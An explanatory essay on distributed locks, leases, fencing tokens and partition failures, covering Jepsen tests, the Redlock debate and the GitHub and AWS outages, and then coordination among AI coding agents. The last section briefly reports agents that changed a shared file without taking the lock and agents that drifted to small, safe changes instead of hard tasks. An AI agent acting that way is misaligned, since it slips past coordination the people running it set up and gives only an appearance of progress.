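Kingsbury also tested databases directly with his tool Jepsen, which runs a database on several machines, sends it a stream of requests and cuts network links while it handles them. After repairing the network, Jepsen compares the writes that the database acknowledged with those it still holds. Losing an unacknowledged write can be acceptable, since the client had no confirmation that it succeeded, but losing an acknowledged write violates the database's guarantee.

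In June 2014 Kingsbury published a test of Elasticsearch 1.1.0 on five nodes, configured to require at least three nodes for a leader, the correct majority. Jepsen cut the links between nodes 1 and 2 on one side and nodes 4 and 5 on the other for five minutes. Node 3 could still reach all the others, so each side could count three nodes. Elasticsearch had no rule that a node may support only one leader at a time, and node 3 supported both. Both leaders accepted writes, and when the links came back, one leader's data overwrote the other's.

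Kingsbury then tried simpler faults and simpler writes:

| Fault and type of write | Acknowledged | Lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sides sharing node 3, updates to a document | 1,744 | 645 | 37% |
| Two sides sharing node 3, new documents only | 1,876 | 688 | 37% |
| Repeated clean splits into random halves, new documents | 846 | 25 | 3% |
| Leader cut off once, new documents, one run | 744 | 31 | 4% |
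| Leader cut off once, new documents, another run | 538 | 484 | 90% |

New documents can't conflict with each other, so Elasticsearch could have kept the ones written on both sides. The last two rows show the fault that Banon had expected it to survive. Results for that fault varied widely, and some runs lost nothing. Kingsbury suspected that an isolated leader kept acknowledging writes that no majority had stored, but he had not confirmed this. The percentages can't be used to estimate everyday losses, because Jepsen kept the network broken for much of each test.

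In a 2015 retest of version 1.5.0, also published on Aphyr, two leaders now overlapped for about 90 seconds instead of the whole partition, and Elasticsearch lost 20 acknowledged documents in the example given. Elastic, which develops Elasticsearch, has since added Jepsen's published lost-write scenarios to its own tests.

Jepsen still finds such faults. In *NATS 2.12.1*, Kingsbury (2025) describes a message-streaming system that wrote data to disk every two minutes instead of before acknowledging it. If one node's operating system crashed while the network was slow, the system could lose committed writes and end up in lasting split-brain.

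### 136 failures in 25 systems

In *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems*, Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues (2018) studied 136 network-partitioning failures in 25 widely used databases, file systems, message queues and other programs. Of these, 88 came from the developers' public issue trackers and 16 from Jepsen reports. They found the other 32 with NEAT, a testing tool they built that cuts links between nodes in a chosen pattern and issues requests in a fixed order.

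They counted a failure as catastrophic if it crashed the system or broke one of its guarantees, and reported that about 80% of failures were catastrophic. Their count by system gives 104 of 136, or 76%. The most common damage was lost data, in 27% of failures. Broken locks, including locks with two holders at once, made up 8%. In 90% of cases the client got no error or warning, and in 21% the damage outlasted the partition.

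The sample leaves out reports that developers marked as minor and failures that a simple crash could also cause. The 80% figure therefore applies to serious partition bugs, and doesn't mean that 80% of partitions do serious harm.

Cutting off a single node could trigger 88% of the failures. A three-node cluster was enough to reproduce 83% of them, and the rest needed five nodes. Most failures also needed no more than three other events, such as a read or a write, so developers could have found most of them with a few virtual machines on one physical machine. Instead, they had usually tested one component on one side with a simulated broken link, which can't reveal what happens when both sides keep running.

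Some designers had tried to prevent damage by letting clients reach only one side of a partition, but 64% of the failures involved clients on one side only or no client requests at all. In the message queue RabbitMQ, a node that lost contact with the leader, but not with the other nodes, could become leader with no client involved. When the old leader detected that it had been replaced, it started working as a follower while still working as leader, and the whole system hung.

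Leader election played a part in 40% of the failures, more than any other mechanism, although 15 of the 25 systems elected leaders by majority. The election failures divide as follows:

| Flaw | Share of election failures |
|---|---|
| The old leader carries on after the election of a new one | 57% |
| The nodes elect a leader with incomplete data | 20% |
| A node votes for two candidates | 19% |
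| Conflicting rules prevent any node from winning | 4% |

The overlap in the first row arises when A keeps leading until its next check. In three of the databases, an isolated leader could no longer change data but still answered reads from its own copy, so it returned old values. The second flaw came from shortcuts in choosing a leader, such as picking the node with the longest log or the lowest identifier. A node from the minority side could win this way, and the others would then delete newer data to match its copy.

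Of the failures on the public lists, 47% required a redesign. Those repairs took an average of 205 days, compared with 81 days for ordinary programming errors.

### When some nodes can still reach both sides

In the running example, A and B can't reach each other, but both can reach S. Engineers call this a partial partition, and it caused 29% of the failures that Alquraan and colleagues studied. *Partial Network Partitioning* (Alkhatib, Udayashankar and colleagues, 2022) describes a real case in B4, a Google network. The standby controller lost contact with the active one while both could still reach the network's switches. The standby took over, so B4 had two active controllers.

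*Understanding Partial Network Partitioning* (Alfatafta, Alkhatib and colleagues, 2020) analysed 51 failures caused by partial partitions in 12 systems. About 75% were catastrophic, 84% gave the user no warning, and all of them could be triggered by cutting some of a single node's links. Several of the cases also appear in the same research group's 2018 study, so the similar percentages aren't independent confirmation.

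A partial partition is dangerous for elections because a node can receive messages from both candidates. Without Raft's limit of one vote per term, that node can elect both while working correctly.

A cluster can avoid having two leaders at once and still lack a stable one. In MongoDB, two nodes, A and B, could use a third, C, to break ties. If A was the leader and its link to B failed, B called an election, C voted for B, and C told A to step down. A then received no heartbeats from B, called another election and won C's vote. A and B kept replacing each other until the link recovered, and the database served no requests during elections. The remedy is for C to ignore calls for an election while it can reach the current leader, so that A stays in charge.

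A separate lock service has a similar weakness, because it may be able to reach a leader that the other nodes can't. The message queue ActiveMQ chose its leader through ZooKeeper, a lock and coordination service. If the leader lost contact with the other ActiveMQ nodes but not with ZooKeeper, those nodes had to stop work, and ZooKeeper didn't replace the leader because it could still reach it.

The opposite case is a coordinator that gives a healthy node's work to another node. In the database HBase, a master that lost contact with a server assigned that server's logs to a new one. The old server could still reach the shared storage and start another log there. The master didn't know about this log, so its entries were lost. HBase's developers fixed this by having the master rename the old server's directory in the shared storage before reassigning its logs, which prevents the old server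 from making more changes there. This is fencing that uses a changed name instead of a rising number.

General remedies often stopped far more machines than the fault had affected. The database VoltDB keeps the largest group of nodes that can all reach each other and shuts down the rest. If any data has copies only on the nodes it shut down, the whole cluster stops. Alfatafta and colleagues calculated that, with three copies of everything, losing 10% of the nodes this way gives a more than 50% chance that the whole cluster stops. RabbitMQ can make a node pause when it can't reach another node that its neighbours can reach. In a test with 15 nodes, separating one node from 13 others made 12 pause.

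With Nifty, their own remedy, each node monitors its connections to all the others. If node A can't reach node B directly, Nifty routes their traffic through node C. In tests with six systems, this hid partial partitions with negligible overhead, though the intermediate nodes have to carry the extra traffic. Nifty can't help in a complete partition, where no such route exists.

### GitHub, October 2018

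At 22:52 UTC on 21 October 2018, routine maintenance to replace failing optical equipment cut off GitHub's main East Coast data centre from its East Coast network hub for 43 seconds. The break led to an outage.

GitHub stored data such as accounts and comments in groups of MySQL databases, each with one primary server for writes and many copies for reads. A program called Orchestrator chose the primaries, and its nodes used Raft to agree on decisions. During the 43 seconds, the Orchestrator nodes on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud could still reach each other, so they formed a quorum and moved the primaries west. Once the connection returned, GitHub's applications sent their writes to the West Coast.

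The vote was valid, and according to GitHub, Orchestrator behaved as configured. But its nodes voted only on which server should lead. Unlike the voters in a Raft database, they didn't hold the data or vote on individual writes, so they could choose a server that lacked writes the old primary had accepted. The new West Coast primaries were missing several seconds of those writes.

Fencing the East Coast primaries would have stopped further writes there, but it couldn't have copied the writes those servers had already accepted as rightful leaders. An earlier Aphyr test of MongoDB found the same effect on a larger scale. The database lost 2,381 of 5,700 acknowledged writes (42%) because the old leader had accepted writes that the other nodes had not copied. The test showed no sign of two leaders, and its clients had not asked the database to confirm that it had applied their writes.

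To prevent the gap, GitHub would have had to make each write wait for a server on the other coast, a delay its applications couldn't tolerate. The failover caused a similar delay, because East Coast applications now had to send most of their database calls across the country, and many users found the site unusable.

By the time the engineers understood the problem, the West Coast servers had accepted nearly 40 minutes of writes. GitHub decided to keep the West Coast data and rebuild the East Coast servers from it and backups. Copying several terabytes from remote storage took hours. The primaries returned to the East Coast at 11:12 the next day, but dozens of read copies were still hours behind, so users could see old data.

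GitHub had also paused webhooks, the automatic messages that tell other companies' systems about changes, and builds of the websites it hosts. More than five million webhook events and 80,000 builds were waiting when it resumed. The system dropped about 200,000 expired webhook messages before engineers noticed and extended the expiry time. GitHub declared the site healthy at 23:03.

Afterwards, GitHub decided to stop Orchestrator from moving primaries between regions, while still allowing automatic elections within a region. It also sped up a project to run the site from several data centres at once, so that it could lose one without users noticing.

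## 2016–2025: The dispute over clocks and numbered locks

Many programmers used Redis, a fast in-memory database, for locks instead of a dedicated lock service. In 2014 Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez), the creator of Redis, published Redlock, a method of taking one lock across several Redis servers. In February 2016 Kleppmann argued against using it where a mistake could damage data, and Sanfilippo replied the next day. They disagreed over how far a lock should rely on time and how useful a lock is without a numbered token.

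### A lock from five servers

A program can take a lock on a single Redis server with one command. The command creates an entry under the lock's name if none exists, and sets the time after which the server will delete it, the TTL ("time to live"). The program puts a random value in the entry and, to release the lock, deletes the entry only if that value is still there. Without this check, a slow program might delete a lock that another program has since taken.

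If the server crashes, nobody can get the lock. A standby server doesn't solve this safely, because Redis copies each change to the standby only after answering the program. If A gets the lock and the server crashes before copying the entry, the standby takes over without it and gives the same lock to B.

Redlock uses several independent servers, typically five, that copy nothing to each other. Sanfilippo describes these steps:

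1. A notes the time, T1.
2. A asks each server for the lock, using the same random value everywhere. For a 10-second lock it gives up on a silent server after 5 to 50 milliseconds, so that a dead server doesn't use up the term.
3. A notes the time again, T2. It has the lock only if at least three servers granted it and T2 − T1 is less than the TTL.
4. If A fails, it releases the lock on all five servers and tries again after a random delay.

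No server can have created its entry before T1, so every entry lasts until at least T1 + TTL. At T2, A can therefore count on the lock for

remaining validity = TTL − (T2 − T1) − allowance for clock drift

*The Redlock Algorithm*, a later page on Sanfilippo's website, gives 1% to 2% as a typical allowance. If the TTL is 10 seconds, A spends 0.2 seconds collecting grants, and the allowance is 0.1 seconds, A has 9.7 seconds left. Gray and Cheriton's leaseholders make the same deduction. During those 9.7 seconds, at least three servers refuse everyone else, so B can't get a majority.

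As with earlier leases, servers must handle restarts carefully. Each server must either write every entry to disk before answering, which is slow, or stay out of use after a restart until every old lock has expired. Sanfilippo says the second option lets a few servers handle hundreds of thousands of locks a second.

### What the lock is for

Kleppmann first distinguishes locks used for efficiency from locks used for correctness. If two programs held an efficiency lock at once, the company might pay five cents more for computing, or a customer might get the same email twice. If two programs held a correctness lock at once, a file might be corrupted, or a patient might get the wrong dose of a drug.

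Kleppmann thinks five servers are a waste when a lock is only for efficiency. One Redis server is enough, and everyone can see that such a lock is approximate. When correctness depends on the lock, he argues that Redlock is unsuitable for two reasons, despite its majority vote.

### Pauses that outlast the lease

A process pause is a period in which a running program does nothing and does not detect that time is passing. Programs in many languages pause for garbage collection, which clears memory they no longer need. Most of these pauses are short, but some have lasted several minutes. A program may also pause because it is waiting for a slow disk or a turn on a busy processor, or because an administrator has suspended it by accident. The database HBase once had a bug involving such pauses.

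No lease is long enough to rule this out, and a process can still pause between its last check of the lease and the write. A slow network has the same effect. Kleppmann cites a 2012 incident in which GitHub's network delayed packets for 90 seconds.

Fencing tokens deal with both, as when the store refused token 33 after receiving 34. But Redlock doesn't generate a rising number. Its random values have no order, a counter on one Redis server would fail with that server, and counters on several servers would drift apart. Kleppmann suspects that generating a reliable rising number would take a full agreement protocol. A system that already runs such a protocol could also use it for locks.

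### Clocks that jump

Kleppmann also objected that Redlock needs reliable clocks even to keep two programs from holding the lock at once. Redis timed the expiry of its entries by the wall clock, which can jump. Suppose there are five servers, R1 to R5, and program A gets the lock from R1, R2 and R3 but can't reach the other two. Then R3's clock jumps forward, so R3 deletes A's entry early. Program B, which can't reach R1 and R2, gets the lock from R3, R4 and R5. Both programs now have three votes out of five. Any two majorities share a server, but this prevents a double grant only if the shared server keeps the first entry until it is due to expire.

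Kleppmann wants any lock that protects data to stay safe when clocks are wrong, as Raft and Paxos do. In those algorithms, bad clocks can only cause delays. He grants that a well-run data centre will satisfy Redlock's assumptions most of the time, but thinks that is not good enough when correctness depends on the lock.

### Sanfilippo's reply

In *Is Redlock safe?* (2016), Sanfilippo objects that Kleppmann assumes the protected resource can refuse writes that arrive out of order. He argues that people mostly want a strong lock because they have no other control over the resource, which may be another company's service or a machine that moves physical objects. He also doubts that a store that can refuse such writes needs a strong lock at all.

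The stock record example supports his argument. Suppose S keeps a version number with the record and accepts a write only if the writer read the current version. A and B both read a stock of 100 at version 7. B sells 50 units and writes 50, which creates version 8. A sells 30 and tries to write 70 based on version 7, so S refuses the write, and A reads again and writes 20. The result is correct without a lock, lease or leader. Thomas's voting sites did much the same with timestamps in the 1970s. A lock would only have saved A a wasted attempt, so in Kleppmann's terms it would be a lock for efficiency.

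The argument is weaker when a job takes many writes. If B has to change ten records, version numbers protect each record separately, and A can still change the seventh while B is working on the third. A numbered lock prevents this if S holds one token for all ten records, because S then rejects every write from A once B has started writing.

Sanfilippo also argues that Redlock's random value can serve as a token. The holder first writes its value into the resource, and its later writes succeed only if that value is still there. If A does this and then stalls, B replaces the value and A's write fails. But if A stalls before writing its value, it can wake up and replace B's value with its own, because S can't tell which value is older. S then accepts A's write and refuses B's, though B holds the lock. The stock record is still correct, because only one of them can write at a time. A store that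 can check the value and write in a single step is also at least as hard to build as one that compares two numbers.

He also suggests that a store able to compare numbers could issue them too. This works if A gets its number and then checks that its lock is still valid. If A skips the check, it may acquire the lock, stall, and get its number after B has got one. A would then have the higher number even though its lock had expired.

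Sanfilippo says Redlock needs much less accurate clocks than Kleppmann implies. Like other leases, it needs only a limit on clock drift. An error of up to 10% in counting five seconds would be acceptable, and he thinks any ordinary computer can manage that. He says clock jumps come from administrators or badly configured synchronisation software, and operators can prevent both. He adds that an administrator could also break Raft by overwriting its log file, which nobody treats as a flaw in Raft.

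Sanfilippo also found a mistake in one of Kleppmann's examples, in which a client pauses while the servers' grants are on their way to it, wakes up after they have expired, and believes that it has the lock. A Redlock client would discover that the grants had expired, because it reads the clock after they arrive. Sanfilippo recommends this check for other lock services too, since any of them can deliver a grant too late. A client that pauses after the check can still act on an expired lock, but every lock that expires has that problem.

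### What each side conceded

Sanfilippo agreed that Redis should measure expiry with a clock that never jumps, and promised to make the change within weeks. The documentation for Valkey, a database that developers split off from Redis, still describes expiry as following the wall clock, though the page is marked as under review.

According to dbaplus Community's *Redlock vs Antirez*, a digest of the online discussion, Kleppmann conceded the point about late grants. He agreed that delays between a program and the lock servers are harmless, but said that delays between the program and the resource are not. In an update to his article, he wrote that Sanfilippo had made some good points but that he stood by his conclusions.

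The programmer Julia Evans, in *til clock skew exists* (2016), found it easy to believe that programs can pause for a long time and that messages can arrive a second or two late. She thought either one alone was enough to make Redlock unsafe, because a program that accounts for one pause can pause again afterwards.

The disagreement is therefore narrower than the titles suggest. Pauses are a problem for every expiring lock, including those from systems that Kleppmann prefers. Redlock, however, doesn't record which grant came later, so nothing downstream can correct its errors. If a consensus system issues the lock and the resource checks tokens, a bad clock causes delays, but with Redlock it can cause data loss. Redlock's documentation has moved some way towards this view. Valkey advises its users to implement fencing tokens with any distributed lock, and *The Redlock Algorithm* recommends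 consensus systems where correctness has to be absolute. It still lists external resources with no checks of their own among Redlock's proper uses, a case for which Kleppmann had no better lock to offer.

### Jepsen tests a lock built on Raft

Kleppmann doubted that Redlock would survive a Jepsen test, and Sanfilippo said he would welcome one. Four years later Kingsbury tested the locks in etcd, which uses Raft and so is the kind of system Kleppmann had recommended. Jepsen's *etcd 3.4.3* (2020) found no fault in how etcd stored ordinary data, even with network partitions, paused nodes and clocks off by hundreds of seconds. But it also found that two clients could hold the same lock at once.

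In Jepsen's most practical test, five processes used an etcd lock to take turns updating a set of numbers held in memory. Each process took the lock, read the set, and about a second later wrote back the whole set with one number added. If two processes overlapped, one number was lost. With two-second leases and a pause every five seconds, Jepsen could reliably cause the loss of about 18% of the updates that etcd's clients had reported as successful. That figure is a poor guide to everyday losses because the settings were harsh, with the work taking half the lease. But with leases of one to three seconds, two clients could hold the lock at the same time after a few minutes, even in a healthy cluster.

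Part of the cause was a bug, which the etcd team fixed. If a client lost its lease while waiting for the lock, etcd would still report that the client had the lock. According to Jepsen, longer leases also make overlaps rarer, but nothing in the lock service can rule them out.

In another version of the test, each process stored its update in etcd, using a transaction that succeeded only if the process's lock entry still existed, and no updates were lost. For resources outside etcd, Jepsen recommends sending the lock's revision, a number that etcd increases with every change, as a fencing token. The etcd team agreed that its lock guarantees exclusion only for data inside etcd, and only when transactions check the lock entry. The team's example programs now include a note that a lock service based on leases cannot, in general, provide mutual exclusion.

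This gave some support to both sides of the 2016 exchange. A lock built on a consensus protocol failed in the way Sanfilippo had said every expiring lock would, and the remedy was the one Kleppmann had proposed. Vendors drew the same conclusion. Hazelcast's *Distributed Locks are Dead; Long Live Distributed Locks!* introduces FencedLock, a product whose design requires every component of the system to take part in the protocol.

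Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many machines, has the same limit. Its documentation states that its library for electing a leader does not guarantee that only one client acts as leader. The leader keeps renewing a shared record, and a standby takes over if the record doesn't change for a set time on the standby's own clock. In Kubernetes's own components, the standby waits 15 seconds by default, and a leader that can't renew the record gives up after 10. The clocks don't have to show the same time, but both nodes may act if the standby's clock runs more than about one and a half times as fast as the leader's. A paused leader can overlap with its successor at any clock speed. Kubernetes limits the damage to its own data by refusing updates based on an outdated version of an object.

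### Storage that refuses stale writers

In 2016 Sanfilippo regarded stores that could check writes as the exception, but they have since become more common. Object stores, the cloud services in which companies keep files and backups, now generally support conditional writes, which succeed only if the stored object is in the state the writer expects. Google's and Microsoft's stores had supported them for years before Amazon's S3 did. In 2024 S3 added a form that creates an object only if none has that name, and later that year one that replaces an object only if it hasn't changed since the writer read it.

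The first form alone is enough to build fencing. Suppose leader A and its successor B keep a shared log in the store, with each entry a separate numbered object. When B takes over, it creates the next entry, number 120, which records that B now leads. If A resumes and tries to create entry 120, the store rejects the write. A then reads the entry, finds that B now leads, and stops. The store needs no built-in support for leaders or tokens.

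The second edition of Kleppmann's book *Designing Data-Intensive Applications*, written with Chris Riccomini, still argues for fencing but accepts a conditional write, which fails if anyone else has changed the object, as a sufficient substitute for a numbered token. This is close to the check Sanfilippo proposed. It doesn't solve the problem for services that don't offer conditional writes, such as a mail server or a supplier's ordering system.

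### Clocks that report their own error

Other engineers improved the clocks. Google's Spanner database gets the time from a service called TrueTime, which returns an interval guaranteed to contain the true time. According to Davis and colleagues, each Google data centre has several machines that supply the time, most with satellite receivers and the rest with atomic clocks. The average error was 4 milliseconds in 2012. A clock that loses contact with its time source reports a wider interval, so the programs relying on it wait longer instead of making a mistake.

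A server can use such intervals to tell whether a lease recorded on another machine has ended. It adds the lease's term to the latest time the lease can have begun, then waits until the earliest possible present time is later than the result. With clock errors of 50 microseconds, each interval spans 100 microseconds, so the wait is at most 0.2 milliseconds longer than the lease. Google uses TrueTime only in its own systems, but Amazon has offered its customers clocks accurate to microseconds since 2023.

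Accurate clocks don't help when a program checks its lease and then pauses. They have been most useful for reading, where that pause does no harm.

### Answering reads without asking the others

A Raft leader normally exchanges heartbeats with a majority before every read to avoid returning old data. MongoDB's version takes more work, because it writes an empty log entry for each such read and waits until a majority has stored it. Elections happen too often for the risk of old data to be ignored. Davis and colleagues report that MongoDB's cloud service runs about 200,000 groups of servers and that half of them hold an election each week, which is about one every six seconds across the service.

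A lease lets a leader answer reads without contacting any other server. In the version that Ongaro sketched for Raft, a server won't vote for a new leader if it has heard from the current one within the election timeout. Suppose A leads a group of five servers, itself included, with a timeout of one second. It sends a heartbeat at 0 seconds, and two servers answer. Those two and A won't vote for another leader until one second has passed. Another server, B, would need three votes to become leader, so at least one would have to come from these three. Until shortly before the second is up, A can be sure that no other leader exists and therefore that nobody else has changed the data, so it can answer from its own copy.

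Suppose A checks its lease, stalls for five seconds and then answers. B may have changed the data in the meantime, but A's answer was correct when A checked, which was between the customer's request and the reply. Linearizability, the strictest usual standard of consistency, requires only this of a read. A write that stalls for five seconds is different because it changes S when it arrives.

In LeaseGuard, by Davis and colleagues, the log itself serves as the lease. Each entry records the time interval in which the leader created it. Once a majority has stored an entry, the leader may answer reads alone until the entry reaches a fixed age. Raft's voting rule ensures that any later leader already has that entry, so the new leader can tell from its own log when the old lease ends. It commits no writes before then, so the old leader's answers stay correct. The design also gets rid of a leader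 that can send heartbeats but can't write to its disk. Under earlier schemes, such a leader could keep renewing its lease while no work got done. In LeaseGuard, its lease runs out because it adds no new entries.

Davis and colleagues added this to LogCabin, a database built on the reference version of Raft. Reads no longer needed messages between servers, and write throughput rose from about 1,000 to about 10,000 writes a second because reads stopped competing with writes.

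These gains depend on an assumption about clocks. Davis and colleagues cite a proof by Katsarakis and others that an asynchronous system that has to survive even one crash cannot answer reads locally and still be linearizable. In LeaseGuard, if a clock's true error exceeds its stated bounds, an old leader may return old data while a new one is making changes. The old leader still can't make its own writes final, because a majority has moved on to a higher term. A bad clock can therefore produce a wrong answer but not a second writer, which is a much smaller risk than the one Kleppmann found in Redlock. The wrong answer can still matter if someone acts on it, for instance by promising a customer stock that B has already sold.

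### A stale check at Amazon, October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a failure that a better clock would not have prevented. It began in DynamoDB, a database service that many of Amazon's other services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, which translates internet names into network addresses. A program called the planner regularly produces a new plan for which machines should receive traffic. Three workers, which AWS calls Enactors, run in separate locations, and each picks up the latest plan and applies it to one address after another. Before starting, a worker checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied.

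| Event | Plan in force at DynamoDB's main address |
|---|---|
| Worker 1 checks that its plan is newer, and starts | An earlier plan |
| Worker 1 has to retry several addresses and falls far behind; the planner produces many newer plans | An earlier plan |
| Worker 2 quickly applies one of the newer plans everywhere | The new plan |
| Worker 1 reaches the main address and applies its plan | Worker 1's old plan |
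| Worker 2, clearing up, deletes plans much older than its own | None |

The main address no longer led to any server. Deleting the active plan had also left the system in a state that no worker could fix, so engineers had to repair it by hand. Programs in the region could not open new connections to DynamoDB from 11:48 p.m. until some time between 2:25 and 2:40 a.m.

This is the gap between check and write that Kleppmann described, extended across a whole list of addresses. Each change to an address was a transaction, which kept any address from ending up with a mixture of two plans but did not stop an older plan from replacing a newer one. If the directory had compared the plans' ages at each write, it would have refused worker 1's writes however late they came. Sanfilippo's approach of checking the time again would have narrowed the gap, because the worker could have dropped any plan it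 had held for too long, but it could still have stalled after that check. The clean-up had a similar flaw, since it judged a plan by its age and not by whether it was in use. AWS turned off the planner and the workers worldwide until it could fix the race and add protection against applying wrong plans.

Leases then slowed the recovery. In EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, manager programs hold a lease on every physical server and renew it every few minutes with a check that needed DynamoDB. During the outage the leases gradually expired. Virtual machines that were already running kept running, but a server without a lease can't take new ones. When DynamoDB came back, the managers had so many leases to re-establish that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no procedure for this. Its engineers limited the incoming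 work and restarted some of the managers. Every server had a lease again at 5:28 a.m., three hours after the database had recovered.

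## 2025–2026: AI agents as holders of locks

The workers in Amazon's outage were ordinary programs, but groups of AI agents can fail in much the same way. Let A and B now be two agents that write software together, and let S be their repository, which holds the program's files and their history. The agents act through tool calls, which are requests to outside programs, for example to write a file. Both can reach S the whole time, but neither has up-to-date knowledge of what the other is doing.

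An agent works from its context, the text that the model has received so far. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that a file stays in the context as the agent first read it, even if the file later changes. The agent relies on the old version until something makes it read the file again, which can take a while. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a paper on conflicts between agents, that a simple tool call takes milliseconds, while the model's reasoning between calls takes seconds or minutes.

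In the paper's main example, agent A reads a file that contains a function called f_A and starts writing a second file that uses it. While A's model is still generating, agent B renames the function to func_A. A then saves its file, which refers to a function that no longer exists. Each agent did its own task correctly, and neither wrote to the other's file.

*Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes two copies of the coding agent Claude Code that each created database migration number 267, a file of instructions for changing a database's structure. The two files had the same name but different contents, and the second silently overwrote the first.

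### Twenty agents and one lock file

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes three ways that Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, tried to divide work among agents. In the first, all the agents had equal status and coordinated through one shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, and a lock kept two agents from claiming the same task. Twenty agents ended up with the throughput of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting.

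Amdahl's law gives an estimate of this waiting. If a share p of the work can run in parallel, s workers finish it 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast as one. Twenty agents would be only twice as fast as one if about 47% of the work had to happen one agent at a time, and three times as fast if about 30% did. Updating a status line takes a far smaller share of an agent's time, which fits Lin's report that agents held locks for too long.

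Some agents never released their locks, and some failed while holding one. Others tried to acquire locks they already had, or changed the shared file without taking the lock. The lock was advisory, like Chubby's, so it restrained only agents that tried to acquire it. Expiry would have freed the abandoned locks, but only a check where the file was stored could have stopped writes made without the lock.

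Cursor then replaced the locks with an optimistic check. Agents could read freely, but a write failed if the state had changed since the agent last read it. Lin calls this simpler and more robust. However, no agent was responsible for the hard parts, and the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes. The work went on for long periods without progress.

The third arrangement divided the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start further planners for parts of the project. Each worker took one task, completed it and submitted its changes without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. With this arrangement, hundreds of agents worked on a web browser for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Lin reports "minimal conflicts" but gives no count.

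Cursor did not compare the three arrangements under controlled conditions, and Lin says that the wording of the agents' instructions mattered more than the models or the software around them. But the division of roles held up at a larger scale. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* later described thousands of agents working on the browser project. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, a newer swarm with the same separation of planners and workers reached 1,000 commits, or recorded sets of changes, per second, compared with about 1,000 per hour for the earlier one. The new rate was more than Git, the usual program for managing shared code, could handle.

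### Assigning the work in advance

A controlled experiment supports part of Cursor's experience. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave coding projects to teams of one to five agents. All the agents in a team used the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each project had 20 subtasks and involved writing a library of mathematical functions, analysing simulated data or drawing a picture in code. In the most parallel version, 18 subtasks were independent. In the mixed version, 10 formed a chain in which each step needed the previous one. In the most serial version, 16 depended on one another.

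In half of the experiment, the researchers assigned the subtasks to agents in advance. In the other half, the agents chose their own subtasks and exchanged messages about them. These are the medians:

| Measure | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with a single agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent in each round | 2.64 s | 1.42 s |

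The typical self-organised team was slower than one agent working alone. Its agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote files that teammates had written, and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were finished. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without completing anything.

With fixed assignment, however, one slow agent made the others wait, whereas agents that chose their own subtasks could pick up unfinished work. On the most serial projects, teams with assigned work were only 1.13 times as fast as a single agent and used 5.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

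The experiment did not include a team that chose its own work in a store that rejected outdated writes, so it can't show whether assignment works better than the kind of check that Cursor tried second. The projects were also small, and the researchers knew in advance which subtasks depended on which, whereas a planner on a real project has to discover this.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes 16 agents at Anthropic that wrote a C compiler. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file, named after the task, to the one repository they all shared. If two agents claimed the same task, Git's handling of simultaneous changes forced the second to choose another. The repository settled each claim, so the agents did not have to follow a locking procedure correctly.

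This worked while there were hundreds of failing tests to share out. When the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, each one hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this by using an established compiler for most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler for the rest, so that each agent found different bugs in different files. Anthropic later ran swarms for 12 hours at a time on a text-based fantasy game, because coordination is much harder on projects whose parts depend on one another.

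### When the model takes longer than the lease

An agent that stops working can leave a lock behind, and a lease is the classic remedy. But the right length for a lease depends on how long the holder needs, which is hard to predict for a language model. In *Token Coherence*, Parakhin (2026) designed a service that keeps the current version of each shared document and lets one agent at a time change it. The agent gets a write lease, which lasts 30 seconds by default. If its finished change doesn't arrive in time, the service goes back to the last saved version and lets others write.

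Parakhin ran agents on cloud computers with restricted capacity, where the model's replies took more than 20 seconds. Leases expired while agents were still writing, and the service then discarded valid work. Parakhin had checked the protocol with a model checker, which found no errors, but the checked version had no lease timer, so the check could not reveal this error.

Suppose agent A needs 35 seconds to write a change, but the service takes its lease back after 30. The change arrives too late, and A loses its work. If every attempt takes 35 seconds, A never finishes, even though no rule is broken. A five-minute lease would solve this, but if an agent crashed while holding one, the others could wait up to five minutes.

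Gray and Cheriton faced the same trade-off in choosing a lease term, but they could subtract known delays of a few milliseconds from it. Parakhin has no such figure for models and describes the choice of lease term as heuristic. The time a model takes varies with the length of its answer and the load on the provider's machines.

Short leases normally work because the holder renews them. The program that runs the agent could renew the lease while the model is generating, but this would show only that the program is running, so an agent stuck in a useless loop could keep its lock indefinitely. Carlini reports that Claude can't tell time and will spend hours running tests if nothing prevents it, so the software around the model has to limit how long an agent may hold a lock.

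### The cost of doing the work again

When two transactions conflict, a database can cancel one and run the same code again, typically in less than a second. Escriva explains in *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* that jobs done by agents at the database company Chroma are harder to repeat. They take minutes, and each agent decides what to read by searching and reasoning, so the company has to pay for the searching and reasoning again.

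Lyu and colleagues measured the effect with ten pairs of conflicting tasks from tests of office work and server maintenance. Two agents using the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash worked on each pair at once, ten times under each method. The researchers counted a result as correct if the agents could have reached it by working one after the other.

| Method | Speed compared with working in turn | Main problem |
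|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | Only 13% of results correct |
| Locks held until the task ends | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Check for conflicts, restart if there is one | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per trial, 1.83 times the tokens |
| Notify the other agent, which repairs its work | 1.4 times | An agent misjudged the notice in 5 of 100 trials |

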